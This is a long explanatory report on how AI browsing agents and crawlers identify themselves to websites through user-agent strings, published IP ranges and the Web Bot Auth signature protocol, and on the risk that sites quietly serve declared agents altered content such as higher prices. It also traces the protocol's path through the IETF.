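# Verifiable identity for AI agents and the risk that websites serve them altered content

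## How a website decides what to send each visitor

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to fetch web pages or operate a browser on a person's behalf, for example to find a flight or summarize an article. An agent can identify itself to a website through a line of text in its request, a network address its maker has published, or a cryptographic signature. It can also send requests that look like those of any other browser.

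Declaring its identity makes an agent accountable, because a site that knows whose software is visiting can complain about it, limit it or admit it on agreed terms. The declaration also lets the site reliably single out the agent and send it content that people never see.

### A request and its response

Suppose an online shop sells a suitcase for $200, and three visitors request the suitcase's page on the same afternoon: a person using a browser, a declared agent, and an undeclared agent, whose requests don't state that it is automated. Both agents are shopping for somebody. This situation is now ordinary. Cloudflare Radar's *Spotlight* includes a report on personal agents browsing and buying over the Black Friday weekend of 2026.

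Each visit begins when the visitor's software, called the client, connects to the shop's server and sends a short message. The message names the page the client wants and includes headers, which are lines giving the user's preferred languages, the file formats the client can handle, any cookie the shop stored on an earlier visit, and the user-agent string, which names the client software. The message also comes with a network address, which the server needs to send its reply. The server responds with a three-digit status code (200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist), its own headers and, usually, a page in HTML, the code a browser uses to display text, pictures and buttons.

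Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the information a server has about a request by its origin. Some comes with every request, such as the address and the details of the encrypted connection. The client may volunteer more, such as a user-agent string or a login, and the server adds what it can observe itself, such as the time of day. None of this proves who the visitor is, but a site can act on it. For example, a site that allows each client ten requests a second might allow a hundred from an address that it notices belongs to a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses.

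Web protocols don't require a server to give two clients the same response. Early sites stored each page as a file and sent the same file to everyone. A modern online shop builds the page for each request and fills in values such as the price, so showing a different price to clients with a particular user-agent string takes a line or two of code. Researchers also vary what they send for harmless reasons. In *FP-Agent*, a study of how seven AI agents and 56 students behave on a website, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) gave visitors separate copies of the site so that they could tell the visitors' clicks apart. Each copy's address contained ten random characters, and the server returned a 404 error for any other address.

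An intermediary can also choose what to send on the shop's behalf. Many sites sit behind one that receives requests first, answers some from stored copies and filters out others. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web is behind the network of Cloudflare, a large intermediary.

Each visitor sees only the response to its own request. The encryption behind a browser's padlock symbol assures the visitor that the page came from the shop's domain and that nobody changed it on the way, but it doesn't show what the shop sent to other customers, and there is no public record of that. If the shop quotes the declared agent $230 and a person $200, the agent doesn't see the lower price, and the person has no reason to suspect anything. To find the difference, somebody would have to request the page again in a way that the shop does not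 connect with the agent, and even then an ordinary price change between the two visits could explain the gap. Cloudflare points out that the server, in turn, usually cannot tell whether a person reads the page it sent or a program feeds it into a larger system.

### Kinds of automated visitor

Wang and colleagues divide AI companies' automated visitors into training crawlers, search crawlers, fetchers that respond to a user's question, and agents that operate a browser. Each case involves a site, which owns the page, and an operator, the company or person that runs the automated service. The four types differ most in how the user is involved.

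A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects pages from sites like shops and newspapers to train models. OpenAI is the operator, and no user is waiting for the result. A search crawler, such as Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, copies pages into an index that an AI search service later uses to answer questions. Its users ask their questions after the crawler's visit, so they depend on what the site sent the crawler that day.

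A fetcher, such as Perplexity-User, requests a page because somebody has just asked a question that the page may answer. Its operator is the AI search company Perplexity, and the user reads Perplexity's answer, often without opening the shop's page. Browsing agents run a real browser in which they click, scroll, type and fill in forms, so they can put the suitcase in a basket as well as report its price. Some run in the operator's data centre. Others, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, run inside the user's own browser, so their requests come from the user's home connection with an ordinary browser's user-agent string. Anthropic is still the operator, but to the shop, the visit looks like the user's own.

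Fetchers and browsing agents act for a particular person at a particular moment, and the word "agent" properly covers only them. A false page can do more harm when it reaches them than when it enters a training set. A wrong suitcase price is one of billions of pieces of text in a training set, but a fetcher puts it straight into someone's answer, and a browsing agent with a payment card may spend money because of it.

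In practice, the categories overlap. Weiss and colleagues complain that Google uses a single crawler for both its search engine and its AI products, so a site cannot admit one and refuse the other. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) compiles Cloudflare data on AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026. Mixed-purpose crawlers made up 38.9% of it, compared with 47.6% for training, 8.3% for search and 3.7% for visits triggered by a user. The last figure surely undercounts agents, because it relies on the purposes that operators declare, and a browsing agent that looks like a person has declared none.

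Automated clients made 57.5% of the requests for web pages that Cloudflare saw in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put the share at more than half. The figure includes every kind of bot, from traditional search crawlers to attack tools, but it counts only requests for HTML pages, as Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* specifies. TechnologyChecker counts all requests, including those for images, scripts and other parts of a page, and puts the bot share at only 35.5% for the third quarter. That share is probably lower because a person's browser follows each page request with many more for the page's parts, while many bots request only the HTML. People also remain well ahead in time spent online, according to Tom's Hardware.

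Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called sorting bots from people "a bit messy", and some agents probably go undetected as a result. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that detection systems catch traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. Browsers controlled by agents often do neither. Osmonbekov also cites a report by the security firm HUMAN in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, roughly an eightyfold rise, though it must have started from a very low level.

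### Ordinary variation, open formats, refusal and cloaking

Most differences between visitors' pages are harmless. A site sends French text to a browser that asks for French, a narrow layout to a phone, and an order history to a customer who has logged in. The visitor either asked for the difference or can see it and guess the cause.

Some sites also publish material specifically for software. A shop might offer a plain list of its products and prices without menus or pictures, or an interface through which programs can query its stock directly. Osmonbekov names Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among the companies that have released command-line tools (text-only controls) with agents in mind. Such a format is open because the site announces it and anybody can inspect it. A person who opens the suitcase shop's plain list will also find the $200 price there.

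A site can also refuse a request, usually with a status code in the 400s, such as 403 ("Forbidden"). Cloudflare has revived a long-unused code, 402 ("Payment Required"), to charge crawlers. According to Tech Times, the server responds to a crawler's request with a 402 and a header that gives a price. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with a payment header and receives the page with a 200. Cloudflare's customers send more than a billion 402s a day. By TechnologyChecker's figures, 37.3% of crawler requests received a code in the 400s in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.4% a year earlier. Not all of those were refusals, since a missing page produces a 404, but broken links probably don't explain such a steep rise.

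Refusal may inconvenience the user, but it doesn't mislead them. The agent receives the error code and can report that the shop refused its request, and the user can go and look at the suitcase in person.

Cloaking means serving different content to different types of visitor while concealing the difference. The term comes from search engines, where some sites sent crawlers a page stuffed with popular search terms and showed people something else. Our shop would be cloaking if it recognised the declared agent, sent it a page with a price of $230 and a status code of 200, and gave no sign that people pay $200. The agent would have no error to report, because a status code of 200 means the request succeeded.

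Both parts of the definition are needed. If the shop posts a notice that orders through agents cost $230, it is sending altered content, meaning content that differs in substance from what people get, but this isn't cloaking because the shop hides nothing. Hiding instructions to AI models in white text on a white background isn't cloaking either if every visitor gets the same page. Cloaking doesn't require an intention to cheat customers. Wang and colleagues mention that other researchers have evaluated it as a defence against AI bots, and a publisher who thinks a crawler is stealing its work may feel entitled to send it rubbish. A user whose agent receives the rubbish is still misled. Documented cases of sites sending different content to AI agents go back to 2024.

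For the suitcase shop, the possibilities look like this:

| What the shop does | Person | Declared agent | Undeclared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | $200, in the user's language | $200, in the user's language | $200, in the user's language |
| Open format for agents | $200 on the normal page | $200 in a plain list that anyone can open | $200 on either |
| Refusal of agents | $200 | An error code and no price | $200, unless the shop recognises it |
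| Cloaking against agents | $200 | $230, with no sign that people pay less | $200, unless the shop recognises it |

How refusal and cloaking affect an undeclared agent depends on how well the shop can detect it. A declared agent identifies itself, though the shop may still question whether the declaration is true. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) notes that any client can copy a user-agent string. Cloud companies also share network addresses among their customers and reassign them over time.

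Cryptography offers firmer proof, using a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. The agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature for each request and attaches it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the request and that only a holder of the private key could have made it. Publishing the public key is safe because working out the private key from it would take an impractical amount of computing. If the signature also covers the site's name and an expiry time, an impostor who copies it can't use it on any other site, and can use it on that one only until it expires. Web Bot Auth, a protocol in development, applies this method to automated visitors. The operator puts its public key at a fixed location on its own web domain, and the shop fetches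 it from there. The signature doesn't restrict the shop's reply, so the shop can verify whose agent is asking and still quote it $230.

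## How agents declare themselves to websites

Operators often combine user-agent strings, published IP addresses and signatures to identify their agents. Google-Agent, the client that Google's hosted AI agents use to browse the web at a user's request, has its own user-agent string and a published list of IP addresses, and it signs some of its requests.

### The user-agent string

When Google-Agent requests the suitcase page with a desktop browser, its user-agent string starts with "Mozilla/5.0" and names Linux and Chrome. The string also has "compatible; Google-Agent" in the middle, with a link to Google's description of the agent. OpenAI's search crawler sends a similar line containing "OAI-SearchBot/1.4". OpenAI warns that the version number may change, so a shop should check only for the name. A web server can do this text comparison with a single rule.

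Any client can copy another client's user-agent string. A price scraper that calls itself OAI-SearchBot may therefore get past a shop's block, and the shop may then blame OpenAI for the traffic.

The string can also fail to identify an honest agent, because sites use it both to see who is visiting and to decide which version of a page the browser can display. An agent that drives Chrome may want to present itself as Chrome so that pages work properly, as Meunier and Major point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the current draft of the Web Bot Auth protocol. A string can list several products, so the agent could name Chrome first and itself afterwards, but Cloudflare found in 2025 that agents often sent Chrome's string alone. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, discourages posing as another browser and allows a site to assume that a client doing so wants pages made for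 that browser.

In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison inspected the headers of a request from ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's browsing agent. They included a signature naming chatgpt.com, but the user-agent string was for Chrome. Willison was using Firefox, so the string could not have come from his own browser. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* treats the signature as the stable identifier and the string as unreliable. A website that checked only user-agent strings would have taken the agent for a person, even though the agent had declared itself in the signature.

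### Published addresses

Every request comes with a network address, so an operator can publish the addresses its agents use and let sites check visitors against the list. Google publishes several such lists, including one for common crawlers like Googlebot and one for agents that act at a user's request. Each entry is a range of addresses. For example, 192.0.2.0/24 covers the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

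A site can also check an address through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Google's procedure for a visitor at 66.249.66.1 goes like this:

1. The site asks DNS which name belongs to 66.249.66.1. This is a reverse lookup, and the answer is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. It checks that the name belongs to googlebot.com, google.com or googleusercontent.com.
3. It asks DNS which address belongs to that name.
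4. It confirms that the answer is 66.249.66.1 again.

The site needs the second lookup because whoever controls an IP address can attach any name to it, including one of Google's. Only Google can make a name under googlebot.com point to an address, so an impostor with a false reverse entry would pass the name check but fail the final comparison.

Addresses are much harder to forge than text. If an impostor puts Google's address on its messages, the shop's replies go to Google, so the impostor can't complete the opening exchange of a connection. The usual weakness is that several parties send requests from the same addresses. One of Google's lists covers fetches that Google makes for its cloud customers, such as when a customer's website loads a news feed at a user's request. These addresses have names under googleusercontent.com, so they pass the DNS check. A shop that wants to admit only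 Google-Agent has to check which list an address is on, because a cloud customer's website may have triggered a fetch from a Google address.

The problem is worse for small operators, which usually rent servers from a cloud company. The cloud company owns the addresses and publishes them in its own list. The operator then publishes some of the same addresses again, and Meunier and Major note that little connects this second list to the company renting the servers. When the cloud company reassigns an address, the next tenant inherits the permission websites gave to it. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive and slow, and a previous owner may have left them with a bad reputation. Agents that run in a user's own browser have no operator's address to publish.

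An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each site. That works for a few business partners, but an agent that may visit any shop on the web would need a separate arrangement with each one. If a password leaked, the operator would have to contact every site that uses it to replace it.

### Signing a request

In February 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method that lets a client sign almost any part of a web request. Web Bot Auth, which Rijo calls a "thin profile" of this method, sets rules for which parts an automated client must sign and where a site can find the key.

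The operator puts its public key in a key directory, a short file that it serves over an encrypted connection from its own domain at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Web standards reserve paths that begin with "/.well-known/" for purposes like this, so whoever runs the domain vouches for a key published there. Meunier and Major also let operators publish keys at other addresses, but a key at an ordinary path might belong to somebody who only has a page on that domain.

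Suppose an operator at agent.example sends its agent to the suitcase shop at 15:00 UTC on November 27, 2026, which was Black Friday. Its request might look like this:

```
GET /suitcases/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1795791600;expires=1795791660;
    keyid="b7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
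Signature: sig1=:mZ4k...:
```

The dots stand for the rest of long values, and Signature-Input would normally occupy a single line.

| Part of the request | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys |
| `sig1` | Labels the signature, so that the shop can match up the three headers |
| `"@authority"` | Covers the name of the site, shop.example |
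| `"@method"` and `"@path"` | Cover the action (`GET`, meaning "send me this page") and the page's path |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | Covers the operator's domain, so that nobody can swap in another one |
| `created` and `expires` | Give the start and end of the signature's validity in seconds since 1970, here one minute apart |
| `keyid` | Identifies the public key by a code that anyone can calculate from the key |
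| `tag` | Marks the signature as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems use RFC 9421 too |
| `Signature` | Contains the signature itself |

The items in parentheses are the covered components, the parts of the request that the signature protects. The agent's software writes them out as lines of text, adds the list of components and the values from `created` to `tag`, and signs all of this with the private key. If someone later changes the path or the expiry time, the signature no longer matches.

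An agent's signature must cover the site's name (or the page's full address) and the agent's own Signature-Agent entry, and must include the two times, the key's code and the tag. Covering the method and path is optional. The signature doesn't protect the body of a request, such as the contents of an order form, unless the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too. Meunier and Major left the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and an agent would have to hold a whole upload in memory to calculate the digest before sending it.

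A request can have more than one signature. If an agent uses a remote browser that another company rents out, both can sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The website then has evidence that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

### How a site checks the signature

The shop's software, or an intermediary working for the shop, checks the request in four steps:

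1. It reads the three headers, confirms that the tag is `web-bot-auth` and makes sure that the signature has not expired.
2. It takes the operator's domain from Signature-Agent and fetches the key directory there, unless it has a recent copy. The fetch has to succeed with a status code of 200, and the software must not follow a redirect to another address.
3. It looks in that directory for the key that `keyid` identifies.
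4. It rebuilds the lines of text from the request it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches them.

Meunier and Major require the software to look up the directory's address and the key together. Suppose the shop instead stored every key it had seen in one table, sorted by `keyid`. A scraper could publish a key at scraper.example and visit the shop once under its own name, which would put the key in the table. It could then send a request with agent.example in the Signature-Agent header and sign it with the scraper's key. The shop would find the key, the signature would match, and the shop would log the visit as agent.example's. Agent.example's real operator could neither notice this nor stop it, because the shop would never have fetched that operator's directory. Looking up the pair prevents the false attribution because the scraper's key isn't in agent.example's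 directory.

An impostor might also copy agent.example's public key into its own directory, a risk that Jonathan Hoyland raised at an IETF meeting in November 2025. The impostor can't sign requests without the private key, but it could try to register the copied directory with an intermediary. To prevent this, the operator's server can sign its directory with the private key for each public key listed, which shows that the server holds those private keys. The draft recommends these signatures, and Cloudflare's technical guide, *Web Bot Auth*, requires them.

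Some checks are inconclusive, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified" and to weigh that alongside other clues about the visitor. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its firewall distinguishes four results: a verified signature, an invalid signature, an expired key and an unknown bot.

A successful check gives the shop a verified web address for the agent, which it can log, limit, admit or block much as it would an IP address. The shop can also send the agent different content, a use that Meunier and Major list with the others. Because the address identifies the agent, the operator can change keys without losing its record with the shop. It publishes the new key next to the old one, switches to it, and later removes the old one.

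### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Anyone who obtains a signed request can replay it by sending the same signature again. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but an intermediary that handles the request can copy the signature, and so can anyone who obtains a server's logs. The copied signature works only at the website whose name it covers. If the agent signed only the minimum, the copier can use it for any page and any action on that site until the signature expires. If the agent also signed the method and path, the copier can only repeat the same kind of request to the same page.

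Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. The signature on the ChatGPT agent request that Willison captured was valid for one hour and covered the request's method and path. Cloudflare advises operators that a minute is often enough.

A site can stop replays altogether with a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once and the site records. The captured ChatGPT request contained one. The draft doesn't require nonces, though, and a large site's servers would all need to check a shared record of them before accepting a request. Cloudflare recommends that agents include a nonce but doesn't check it, so a copied signature still works there until it expires.

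A stolen private key is more serious, since the thief can sign new requests to any site. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so an operator can't immediately tell sites that a key is no longer valid. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site to fetch a fresh copy. In the draft's sample directory, sites may keep their copies for a day. Short expiry times on signatures don't help much in the meantime, because the thief can keep making new ones.

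### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at a particular web address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the operator is honest or that anybody authorised the agent's actions. A fraudster can buy a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, then buy another domain if shops block the first. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised".

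A signature is therefore most useful when the site already knows something about the domain behind it. A shop may have good reasons to trust chatgpt.com, but it learns very little from a domain registered yesterday. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, makes the same objection to the whole effort, since a site that knows who is visiting still has to decide whether to let them in.

The signature doesn't identify the user either. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and they suggest keys that stand for a company or a service. A site then can't use the signature to tell apart users of the same agent. This protects users, but if one of them abuses a shop's returns policy, the shop may have to limit the entire service. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem as one of intermediaries that hide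 the user from the server. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on one response, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a scrambled code from which a site can't easily recover the original account name. If the code stayed the same between visits, the shop could still use it to recognise a returning user. A new coalition, whose members' names are not yet public, plans to take agent identity to the IETF.

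Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. The sender could be a person, or a program whose operator is not trying to hide it. Their draft neither requires sites to treat unsigned requests differently nor gives them a reason to. Each site can decide for itself, and may also ask the client for a signature.

If a firewall recognises an agent as a bot, a signature can already determine whether the agent receives a page or an error code. Before November 2025, the AI category in AWS's firewall blocked bots that it could not verify. AWS (2025) then changed the firewall to admit agents with valid signatures by default.

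Meunier and Major say Web Bot Auth is the wrong protocol for agents meant to stay unidentified. It does not support anonymous authentication; the IETF is considering a separate proposal for that.

### From a company's proposal to an IETF draft

Cloudflare published its first version on May 15, 2025, when OpenAI was already signing requests from Operator, an early browsing agent. It proposed both the signature method and mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Ordinary browsers have no such certificate, and their users would see a baffling error if a site requested one, so Cloudflare proposed a flag that agents could send to show they had a certificate. It gave priority to signatures because RFC 9421 was already a standard and because sites can handle a new header more easily than they can change their encryption software.

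Companies then adopted the protocol faster than the IETF could examine it. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its Verified Bots Program, a list of vetted bots. Three weeks later, the agenda for an IETF meeting (IETF, 2025) listed speakers from Cloudflare, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI to explain what they wanted from such a protocol. In late August, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate Cloudflare category for "signed agents", which act for individual users. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

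On October 23, 2025, the IETF formed a working group to standardise ways for automated clients to authenticate themselves to sites that mainly serve people (IETF, *WG Action*, 2025). The group's scope excludes authenticating end users, tracking bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part.

The group met in Montréal twelve days later, and the discussion went badly for the proposal. According to the IETF minutes (2025), several participants asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without letting them discriminate between particular bots, and defended anonymous browsing. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, which needs to see the prices an anonymous person would see but has to identify itself. He also feared that the protocol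 would end up giving well-funded companies preferential access. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps moved too quickly.

The current draft only partly addresses the Consumer Reports objection. Signing is voluntary, so a price checker can leave its requests unsigned, but the results it gets then depend on how each shop treats unsigned visitors.

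The group had planned to send a finished authentication standard to the IETF's leadership by April 2026. Instead, Meunier and Major renamed their draft in June and presented it to the group in July. In August they changed its intended status from informational to proposed standard and merged the separate document on key directories into it. The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, the latest entry in the draft's official record, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Version 00 still appears to be current. It expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group replaces it, and the IETF could still change it considerably before approving a standard.

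### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI signs requests from the cloud browser of ChatGPT Work, one of its agent products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives chatgpt.com as the address of its keys. The hosting company Vercel and the security providers Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN check the signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel admit the browser without further setup, but customers of the other three may have to add a rule to admit it.

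Google is more cautious. It added Google-Agent to its documentation on March 20, 2026, and on May 4 it added instructions for checking the agent's signatures, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google-Agent's requests are signed, with signatures that point to agent.bot.goog. It advises sites to also keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. A site that must avoid delays may send the page first and verify the signature afterwards, but it can then act only against the sender's later requests.

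Amazon offers tools both for signing agents' requests and for verifying those signatures. Its AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser that other companies use for their agents, has offered signing since October 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) presents signing as a way to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to try to block bots. AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* shows that customers choose whether to enable signing, so the same browser can visit a site with or without a signature. AWS's firewall verifies signatures for sites that use CloudFront, Amazon's content delivery network. At launch, it verified them only for those sites.

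Akamai also verifies signatures for its customers, who decide how to respond. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* lists allowing, challenging, delaying and blocking as options. Shopify has also shipped support for signatures, according to Rijo. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard to build systems for agent payments on the same foundation.

Cloudflare verifies signatures across its network and signs the requests of its own cloud browser. It asks operators to register their key directories and vets them before treating their traffic as verified. This fits poorly with the aim of Meunier and Major's draft, which is for signatures to work between an agent and a site that have never dealt with each other. A new operator can follow the draft exactly, but Cloudflare won't treat its traffic as verified on the many sites behind its network until it has approved the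 operator's application.

The formats don't fully match yet either. The September draft requires the labelled form of Signature-Agent that appears in the suitcase request, and Google's instructions use it. According to the August 27, 2026 version of Cloudflare's guide, Cloudflare accepts only an older form without a label. If the guide is accurate and still current, a request that follows the latest draft will fail verification on Cloudflare's network. The draft permits sites to accept both forms during the changeover, and they may well do so, but for now an operator may need to send different headers to different intermediaries.

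For the suitcase shop, the three methods compare as follows:

| | User-agent string | Published IP range | Signed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | A line of text with its name | Nothing extra, since the shop sees the address anyway | Three headers, including a signature with an expiry time |
| What the shop checks | Whether the line contains a name it knows | Whether the address is on the operator's list, or whether reverse and forward DNS lookups agree | Whether the signature matches the request and a key in the operator's directory |
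| Who can forge it | Anyone | Someone who can send requests from the same addresses, such as another customer of the cloud company | Someone who steals the private key or replays a copied signature before it expires |
| How it fails for an honest agent | The agent sends Chrome's string so that pages work | Addresses change hands, and an agent in the user's own browser has no operator's address | The directory is offline, or the shop's software expects another format |
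| What a successful check shows | The client claims this name | The request came from an address the operator lists | A holder of a key at the operator's web address signed the request |

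## What sites, operators and users gain when agents declare themselves

A site that can verify who runs an agent can deal with that operator directly, instead of relying on a shared IP address or a user-agent string that may be false. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a discussion paper for the IETF's working group, lists the reasons a site might want to verify a bot's identity and notes how controversial each one is.

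### What a site can do with a verified name

When a bot sends so many requests that a site slows down, the site usually blocks its address. As Nottingham points out, this also blocks everyone else who uses the address, possibly long after the bot has moved on, and people blocked by mistake get no explanation. If the requests carry a verified name, the suitcase shop can limit agent.example to ten requests a second, whatever addresses it uses, and write to the company. The shop can slow down any client that sends too many requests even without a name, so a name helps most when an operator spreads its requests over so many addresses that no single address seems to send too many.

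Names also help a site check whether crawlers obey robots.txt, a file where the site asks particular bots to avoid particular pages. Compliance is voluntary. Suppose the shop asks agent.example's crawler to avoid its customer reviews, then finds 400 requests for reviews under that name in its log. The operator can blame an impostor if the name comes only from a user-agent string, but that excuse is much weaker if the requests have valid signatures. Nottingham considers this kind of audit uncontroversial. Such audits will catch careless operators more often than dishonest ones, because an operator that intends to ignore the file can leave its requests unsigned.

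Some publishers want bots to identify themselves so that they can charge for their work. Needham and Craig (2025) explained in *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* that the BBC licenses its content to other companies and can't reliably cut off access when a contract ends unless it knows which bots belong to which customer. One-off payments are simpler, because a site selling a single page only needs to know that it has been paid. In August 2026, Cloudflare extended paid access from crawlers to any caller and made identity optional, according to Manic (2026) in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*.

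Sites also want to keep automated visits out of their statistics. If agents comparing prices open a suitcase's page a thousand times, the shop may overestimate how many people are interested in the suitcase. It can easily filter out the declared agents, but it still has to guess which of the remaining visitors are agents.

Signatures could let a site refuse impostors too, but only once the real operator signs every request, because until then an unsigned request in its name may be genuine. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports, based on findings from the security company DataDome, that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around October 12, 2026, and that few carried a signature by the end of the month. A shop that refused every unsigned request in either company's name would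 turn away real customers.

### What operators gain

Sites mostly judge a bot by its IP addresses, so an operator that rents its servers can lose its reputation when its cloud provider changes those addresses. Nottingham argues that an identity independent of addresses would let such operators keep their reputation, which would help them compete with companies that own their networks. Such an identity would also protect a crawler from being blocked because an impostor misbehaved under its name.

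Operators also hope that signing will get their agents past anti-bot systems. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation about its bot-detection service, calls agents "guilty by association" because these systems have long treated automation as a sign of abuse. It concludes that agents will need special treatment to succeed, but gives no figures on how many more tasks they would complete with it. Browserbase, which provides cloud browsers for agents, similarly justifies signing by saying that websites can't tell its customers' agents from malicious bots.

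A large operator probably gains more from being recognised than a small one, because sites risk losing more customers by blocking it. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests a security firm observed in one month. Most requests went to product and search pages, and relatively few to checkout. A shop that blocks one of these operators may therefore lose customers while they are still comparing products, so it has good reason to complain to the operator before blocking it.

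Users benefit mostly indirectly. Their agents fail less often, and a shop has less reason to block them because of what somebody else did.

### One abusive user behind a shared agent

Suppose the service at agent.example brings the suitcase shop 2,000 shoppers a week, all through the same few dozen cloud IP addresses. One evening, a user uses the agent to test stolen card numbers at the shop's checkout, and 300 payments fail.

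If the agent is undeclared, the shop sees a burst of failed payments from cloud addresses. It can block those addresses, but this also shuts out the service's other users and perhaps unrelated customers of the same cloud company, and the card tester may return from another address within minutes. The shop could instead add a CAPTCHA to the checkout, but that would annoy legitimate customers too.

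If the agent declares its operator, the shop can keep its product pages open to agent.example and suspend only the agent's access to checkout. It can also send the operator the times of the failed payments, so the operator can find and close the account responsible. Until the operator does so, 1,999 honest shoppers can't buy a suitcase through the service. Cloudflare describes the same problem, using the example of people who want to order pizza.

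An account identifier would let the shop block only the card tester. The operator could add a pseudonym to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without giving their name. Google asks in its slides for a way to separate traffic like this, but Web Bot Auth doesn't include one. Cloudflare still describes passing on information about the user as future work, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026).

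| | No identity | Operator's identity | Account identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop sees | Failed payments from a group of cloud addresses | Failed payments from agent.example | Failed payments from one account |
| What it can block | The addresses | Agent.example's access to checkout | The account |
| Who else loses access | The service's other users, and perhaps other customers of the cloud company | The service's other users | Nobody, unless several people share the account |
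| How the card tester can return | From a new address | Through another agent service | With a new account |

### Cloudflare's hashed user identifier

Cloudflare already offers a different kind of account identifier, the Hashed User ID, which it promotes in a November 2026 post on agents. Rijo explains that the post rests on an "Intermediation Principle". Under this principle, customers and sites should have the same business relationship and security duties whether or not an agent stands between them. A site could once block an intermediary such as a VPN and ask its customers to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working if most traffic comes from agents.

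The identifier comes from the site's own login page. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, describes a process that would work like this at the suitcase shop:

1. A customer, or an agent acting for her, enters her username and password.
2. Cloudflare, which handles the shop's traffic, recognises the request as a login and reads the username.
3. It calculates a hash of the username, without logging or storing the username itself.
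4. The shop sees the hash in its security dashboard and can set a rule that blocks that user.

The same username always produces the same hash at this shop and a different one at other sites, so the identifier represents the customer's account with the shop, not her account with agent.example. If the card tester checks out as a guest, there is no login to calculate the identifier from. The card tester could also open new accounts, although Lee argues that creating believable accounts is much harder than changing addresses.

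The shop also gets this identifier even if the agent doesn't declare itself, because people and undeclared agents use the same login form. Being able to block one abusive account is therefore a weaker reason for declaring than it first appears. Knowing which agent logged in still helps the shop. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare now shows which agents have acted for each account, so the shop might notice a login by an agent the customer has never used before.

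The hash mainly keeps the customer's username out of Cloudflare's records and prevents two shops from finding shared customers by comparing hashes. It doesn't hide her from the shop, which already has her username and could match it to the hash by comparing login times. The hash also gathers her activity into a single profile. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* lists IP addresses, locations, devices and browsers among the details a site can review for each user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. In this case, the shop may learn which agents a known customer uses and when those agents log in.

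The suitcase shop may not be able to use any of this yet. Cloudflare offers the feature in early access to customers on its enterprise bot-management plan, and a site has to switch it on.

### What companies wanted from the IETF in July 2025

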